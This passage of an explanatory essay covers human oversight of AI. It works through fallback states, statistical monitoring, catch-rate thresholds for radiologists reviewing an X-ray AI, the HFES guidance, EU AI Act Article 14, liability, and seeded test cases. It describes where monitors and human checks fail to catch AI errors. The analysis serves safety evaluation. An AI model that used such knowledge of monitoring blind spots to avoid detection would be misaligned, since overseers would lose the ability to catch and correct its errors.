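When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can switch to a safer state instead of relying on the operator to notice. A car can slow down, an agent can stop before an irreversible action, and a medical AI can withhold its answer. *PolypSAM-Open* proposes showing a warning in place of the AI's outline. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues in which people could perform better when they were told that the AI had left a case to them but were not shown its prediction.

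Withholding the AI's answer after a false alarm leads to extra errors. In the earlier scoring example, operators got 95.1 per cent of cases right with the AI and 84 per cent without it. If a hospital withholds the AI's answer on the 495 ordinary cases that set off false alarms, operators will get about 55 more of them wrong. To offset those errors, their accuracy on the 95 real alarms would have to be 58 percentage points higher without the AI than with it. If the false alarm rate were 0.5 per cent instead of 5, an improvement of 6 points would be enough. A hospital might still accept the extra errors if out-of-boundary errors do much more harm than ordinary ones.

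The fallback state needs its own test. A car that stops in a motorway lane because of fog may cause a collision, and doctors who rarely work without the AI may have lost some of their skill. A fallback also doesn't help when the AI fails silently, because nothing triggers it.

### Monitoring across many cases

An organisation can notice patterns that individual operators cannot, even with a poor monitor. Suppose the monitor in the table checks 500 scans a day and normally raises about 30 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 5. A new scanner then starts to produce a tenth of the scans, all of them unfamiliar to the AI. Alarms rise to about 70 a day, far too many to be chance. The radiologist who receives each alarm may still take it for another false one, but the organisation can see from the daily total that something has changed.

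*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for routine statistical monitoring of medical AI in use. The organisation has to compare some of the AI's outputs with the right answers as well as count alarms, because alarm counts will not reveal errors on inputs that look familiar. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents an algorithm that learns which tasks most need human checks when the budget for checks is fixed. Some checks should still be random, so they can find errors nobody expected.

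Random checks can take weeks to find an error in an AI's blind spot. If a blind spot affects 1 per cent of cases and the AI is wrong on half of those, experts who check 50 random cases a week have a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one such error in any week, and a 92 per cent chance within ten weeks. At 500 cases a day, five days a week, the AI will have made about 125 of these errors in those ten weeks. Such monitoring can limit how long a failure lasts, but it cannot protect the first patients affected or stop a car in time. The organisation can test the monitoring by planting a cluster of errors in the records and measuring how long the staff take to notice.

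### Which aids can help with an unknown blind spot?

| Aid | What someone must know in advance | Effect in an unknown blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of weak conditions | Where the AI fails | None, unless the new failure resembles a known one |
| Practice with AI failures | Some examples of failure | Helps only if better checking carries over |
| Accuracy on similar cases | Right answers for past cases | May show a falsely high figure |
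| Input monitor | What the training data look like | Helps if the input looks unusual to the monitor |
| Explanation | Nothing about the boundary | Helps if the operator can check it; may mislead otherwise |
| Ratings from other models | Nothing about the boundary | Help if the other models do not share the error |
| Conditional delegation | Where the AI works | Protects cases outside the permitted conditions only |
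| Fallback state | What should set it off | Helps only if something sets it off |
| Random checks by the organisation | Nothing about the boundary | Find repeated errors, after some have done harm |

Testers can estimate how well an aid will work in conditions where nobody yet knows the AI fails. They choose a condition in which it is known to fail and keep it from the people who build the monitor, write the warnings and train the operators. The joint test then includes errors from both this hidden condition and disclosed ones. Suppose the aid raises the catch rate from 50 to 80 per cent for the disclosed conditions but only from 50 to 52 per cent for the hidden one. The developer can claim that the aid helps with disclosed weaknesses, but has little basis for claiming that it helps with others. The aid may do even worse in conditions that nobody has found, since testers were able to find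 the hidden one.

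## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

Once a joint test has produced its catch rates, an organisation can accept the system as tested, restrict it to certain conditions, send it back for redesign, stop relying on the operator to catch its errors, or withhold it. The organisation should set the pass mark before it sees the results. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that people can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight.

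In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) assumes that AI used in nuclear safety reviews will make errors and asks whether anyone will catch them. How many errors people need to catch depends on how often the AI makes them and how much harm a missed error does.

### Passing on accuracy and failing on catch rate

In an invented example, a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year. The developer built the AI for fixed machines, which take 9,500 of them. The other 500 come from portable machines, which are outside the AI's boundary conditions. With fixed machines, radiologists make mistakes on 10 per cent of images when working alone and 4 per cent when using the AI.

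Radiologists working alone misread 12 per cent of portable images. The AI misreads 30 per cent, or 150 a year. When radiologists review the AI's readings, they catch 40 per cent of its errors and wrongly override 2 per cent of its correct readings, which leaves 90 missed errors a year and adds 7 new ones.

| Policy | Mistakes, fixed machines | Mistakes, portable machines | Total | Total if each portable mistake counts as 20 |
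|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 950 | 60 | 1,010 | 2,150 |
| AI on all images | 380 | 97 | 477 | 2,320 |
| AI on fixed machines only | 380 | 60 | 440 | 1,580 |

Using the AI on all images raises accuracy from 89.9 to 95.2 per cent, so the system passes on average accuracy. But it increases mistakes on portable images from 60 to 97. To do no worse there than radiologists alone, the radiologists would need a catch rate of at least

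k = 1 − [u − f(1 − e)] / e

where u is the unaided error rate, f the false override rate and e the AI's error rate. This gives 1 − (0.12 − 0.014) / 0.30, or 65 per cent, so a catch rate of 40 per cent fails. Small tests give imprecise rates, so the hospital should require the lower confidence limit to be above 65 per cent.

Patients who need a portable machine are often too ill to move, and a mistake about them may do much more harm. If the hospital had to use the AI on every image or none, the AI would prevent 570 mistakes on fixed machines and add 37 on portable ones. It would do more harm than good if a mistake on a portable machine were more than about 15 times as bad as one on a fixed machine. If portable machines took 20 per cent of the images instead of 5, that threshold would fall to about three times.

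The decision also depends on the AI's error rate. If retraining cut that rate from 30 to 10 per cent on portable images and the other rates stayed the same, there would be 39 mistakes on those images instead of 97. The hospital could then accept the AI for all images, although radiologists would still catch only 40 per cent of its errors.

Until then, the best choice is to restrict the AI to fixed machines. The hospital can enforce this with software that checks which machine took each image. This is safer than a written warning, which a busy radiologist may forget. A restriction works only if someone or something can recognise the excluded condition. Otherwise, the hospital has to wait for a redesign, add a safeguard that does not depend on the radiologist noticing the AI's error, or do without the AI.

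### When operators cannot be the safeguard

For some systems, no realistic test could show that operators are reliable enough. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes a potentially fatal error once in 100,000 journeys, and its customers make a million journeys a day. If drivers catch 90 per cent of the errors, they miss one a day. To miss only one a month, they would have to catch 299 out of 300. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, about 900 drivers would have to meet the error unexpectedly in a test, and all of them would have to correct it. If the developer made the errors ten times rarer, drivers would need to catch only 29 out of 30, and a test with about 90 drivers would be enough if all of them corrected the error.

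Sometimes a calculation can show, without a test, that an operator cannot correct an error in time. A driver who has 0.3 seconds to notice an obstacle in wet fog and brake will not manage it, however good the training. The developer then needs another safeguard, such as making the car slow down in fog. The driver may still prevent some crashes, but the developer should not count on that when arguing that the car is safe.

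HFES recommends that any AI that could cause harm revert to a safe state when it cannot handle a situation, and that no system require operators to exceed human limits. HFES also wants an AI to pass certification before it works without an operator. The developer would have to show that the system is at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired people in realistic conditions, including hazardous ones.

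### What HFES and EU law require

For systems that have an operator, HFES asks for a demonstration that operators can detect the AI's deficiencies and take over in time to avoid an accident. The demonstration has to allow for low vigilance and competing tasks. HFES sets no minimum catch rate or maximum response time, but it says safety should be at least as good as in manual operation, both where the AI is reliable and where it is not. The hospital's AI would fail that standard on portable images.

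HFES is a professional society, so its recommendations are not binding. It repeated them to the US government in *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership*. US defence guidance also lacks a required catch rate. *Safe and Effective* (2025), by the think tank CNAS, recommended turning the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI into measures that testers can assess.

The European Union's AI Act does have legal force. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must provide these systems in a form that enables overseers to:

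- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 sets no measurable threshold for any of these. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, because people who know about the bias can still have it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

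The requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. It did not change the wording of Article 14. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, only contracts can determine whether a human fallback has to work.

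One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing one on human oversight at the Commission's request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The German standards institute, DIN, published a draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and invited comments until 7 October. The draft has clauses on reaction time, what to do when a person cannot intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias. The clause headings don't show that the final standard will set a pass mark.

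A legal pass mark would be hard to write. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough", and that how well oversight works depends on the technology, the person and the setting. Regulators could avoid some of this difficulty by comparing results with an unaided baseline, but they would still have to decide which conditions to test and how to weigh different mistakes. The baseline itself can also be unacceptably low.

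Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that overseers have had training and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but overseers may still miss most errors. An empirical test would count the errors they catch, but it costs more and the results may not apply elsewhere. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for example by requiring a test when the checklist result is unclear.

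Asking operators what they would do can't replace testing them. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act wrongly assumes oversight will be effective, and calls for a test of each high-risk application. This goes further than Langer, Lazar and Baum's combined approach, and it is the better rule for a system whose safety depends on the operator, because a checklist can't show what share of errors operators catch.

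### Who is responsible for a missed error?

HFES argues that developers should be liable for how their systems perform. Users often do not know when a system cannot work properly, so HFES considers it inappropriate to hold them accountable for its failures. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch, in which operators remain responsible for the consequences even as automation reduces their involvement and understanding.

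Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the provider, usually the developer, while Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the division of responsibility for automation bias as uneven. A provider can warn about the bias, but the deployer controls the workload and the time allowed for each case.

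*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if people cannot oversee an AI agent effectively by reacting to its actions, the provider must also design the agent so that people can set limits on it beforehand. Deployers would still have to choose suitable limits for their own work.

Some evidence also favors leaving operators with part of the responsibility. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of omission and commission, while merely following procedures did not protect against errors as well. Teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumed someone else had checked.

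But accountability can't help an operator catch an error that the available information does not reveal. A joint test can help distinguish such errors from those that operators miss for other reasons. If experts with plenty of time cannot find an error, it is unreasonable to blame an operator for missing it. If experts find it easily but operators with a hospital's normal workload do not, the hospital probably needs to change the workload. Individual carelessness was a poor explanation when 28 per cent of drivers in the Volvo experiment hit an object they were looking at.

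### Can an oversight requirement do harm?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found that most of the evidence suggested people could not reliably do what the policies required. Green found that the policies therefore made flawed algorithms look acceptable and let the agencies and companies responsible for those algorithms shift the blame to frontline staff.

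One of Green's examples is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they also used their own discretion. The court upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the program. Green objects that the program can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it cannot change any.

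In another example, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the technology's suppliers more responsible than the officers, because the chief and suppliers decided to use a system with such a high error rate.

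Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. Without that evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm in its decisions, even with a person in charge.

Gaube and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that oversight can reduce the likelihood and severity of harm if organisations give named people the training, information, time and authority they need. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for these people: taking over when the AI fails, detecting and correcting its individual errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. An organisation should say which goal it claims to meet, since evidence that it meets the first does not show that it meets the others.

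Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for planning oversight. They tried it on a hiring system with two overseers and found a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other. This shows that planning can expose weaknesses, but not that the resulting oversight works. They acknowledge that poor oversight can create an illusion of control and make scapegoats of the people in charge.

Both sides accept that having a person present is not enough and that there must be evidence that oversight works. The court study, in which law students made fewer mistakes with an AI tool than without it, is a reason not to dismiss such arrangements altogether. Green also objects that even perfect oversight would not justify an algorithm whose purpose is unjust, and could make the algorithm harder to oppose. No joint test can answer that objection. Measuring how many false matches officers catch, for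 example, does not settle whether police should use facial recognition at all.

### Seeded cases in live work

A test before deployment covers only the failures that testers thought to include. Mitchell and colleagues add that thorough testing of AI agents costs more than most deployers can afford. Organisations therefore need to keep testing operators once a system is in use.

Airports have long tested X-ray screeners with *threat image projection*. Software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and screeners do not know when the next one will appear. A message then tells the screener whether they caught or missed it. Airports can use the results to score screeners, but judging one person fairly takes many results and a wide variety of threats. The scores measure how well screeners find projected images, and real bombs are too rare for airports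 to check whether screeners would find them equally often.

A hospital could seed wrong AI readings among real ones in the same way, as long as it withdraws each one in time. Suppose 40 radiologists each see one seeded error every two weeks, among about 500 ordinary cases. In a year, the hospital would collect 1,040 results. If the radiologists caught 40 per cent of the seeded errors, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points for the whole department, but about 19 points for one radiologist with 26 results. The hospital could use these results to detect a decline across the department, but not to rank its staff.

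Immediate feedback may help radiologists learn, but it also reminds them that they are being tested. To see how much this matters, the hospital could delay feedback for half of the radiologists and compare the two groups. It should also keep adding new kinds of error, including errors found in service, or radiologists will learn to recognise the seeded cases.

### Retesting and near misses

An update that changes the AI's errors should trigger a new test of the operators, even if the new version is more accurate. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to retest operators and whether a change of staff should also trigger a test.

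Suppose an update halves the AI's error rate on portable images, from 30 to 15 per cent, but the remaining errors are subtler and radiologists catch only 20 per cent of them, down from 40. Radiologists would then miss 60 AI errors a year and make about 8 false overrides, or about 68 mistakes in total. That is fewer than the 97 before the update, but more than the 60 they would make without the AI. The hospital should keep the restriction, and its contract should let it postpone updates until it has tested them.

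Reports of *near misses*, errors that someone corrected in time or that happened to do no harm, can reveal problems before a patient gets hurt. HFES recommends that organisations share data on accidents and incidents with government agencies. Including near misses in that data would provide many more cases to learn from, but staff may not report them if they expect punishment.

Near-miss reports alone cannot give a catch rate, because operators cannot report errors they did not notice, but checking a random sample of cases can provide an estimate. Suppose radiologists report 60 corrected AI errors in a year. Experts then check a random tenth of all cases and find 15 AI errors, of which the radiologists had corrected 6. The catch rate is about 40 per cent, and the AI probably made about 150 errors in total. With only 15 errors in the sample, these estimates are rough, and they leave out any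 errors that the experts also missed.

Sharing reports also helps find rare blind spots. A hospital that sees one strange error a year may treat it as a fluke. A regulator with reports from 100 hospitals could notice that most of those errors came from the same model of portable machine, and warn the hospitals that have not yet seen the error.
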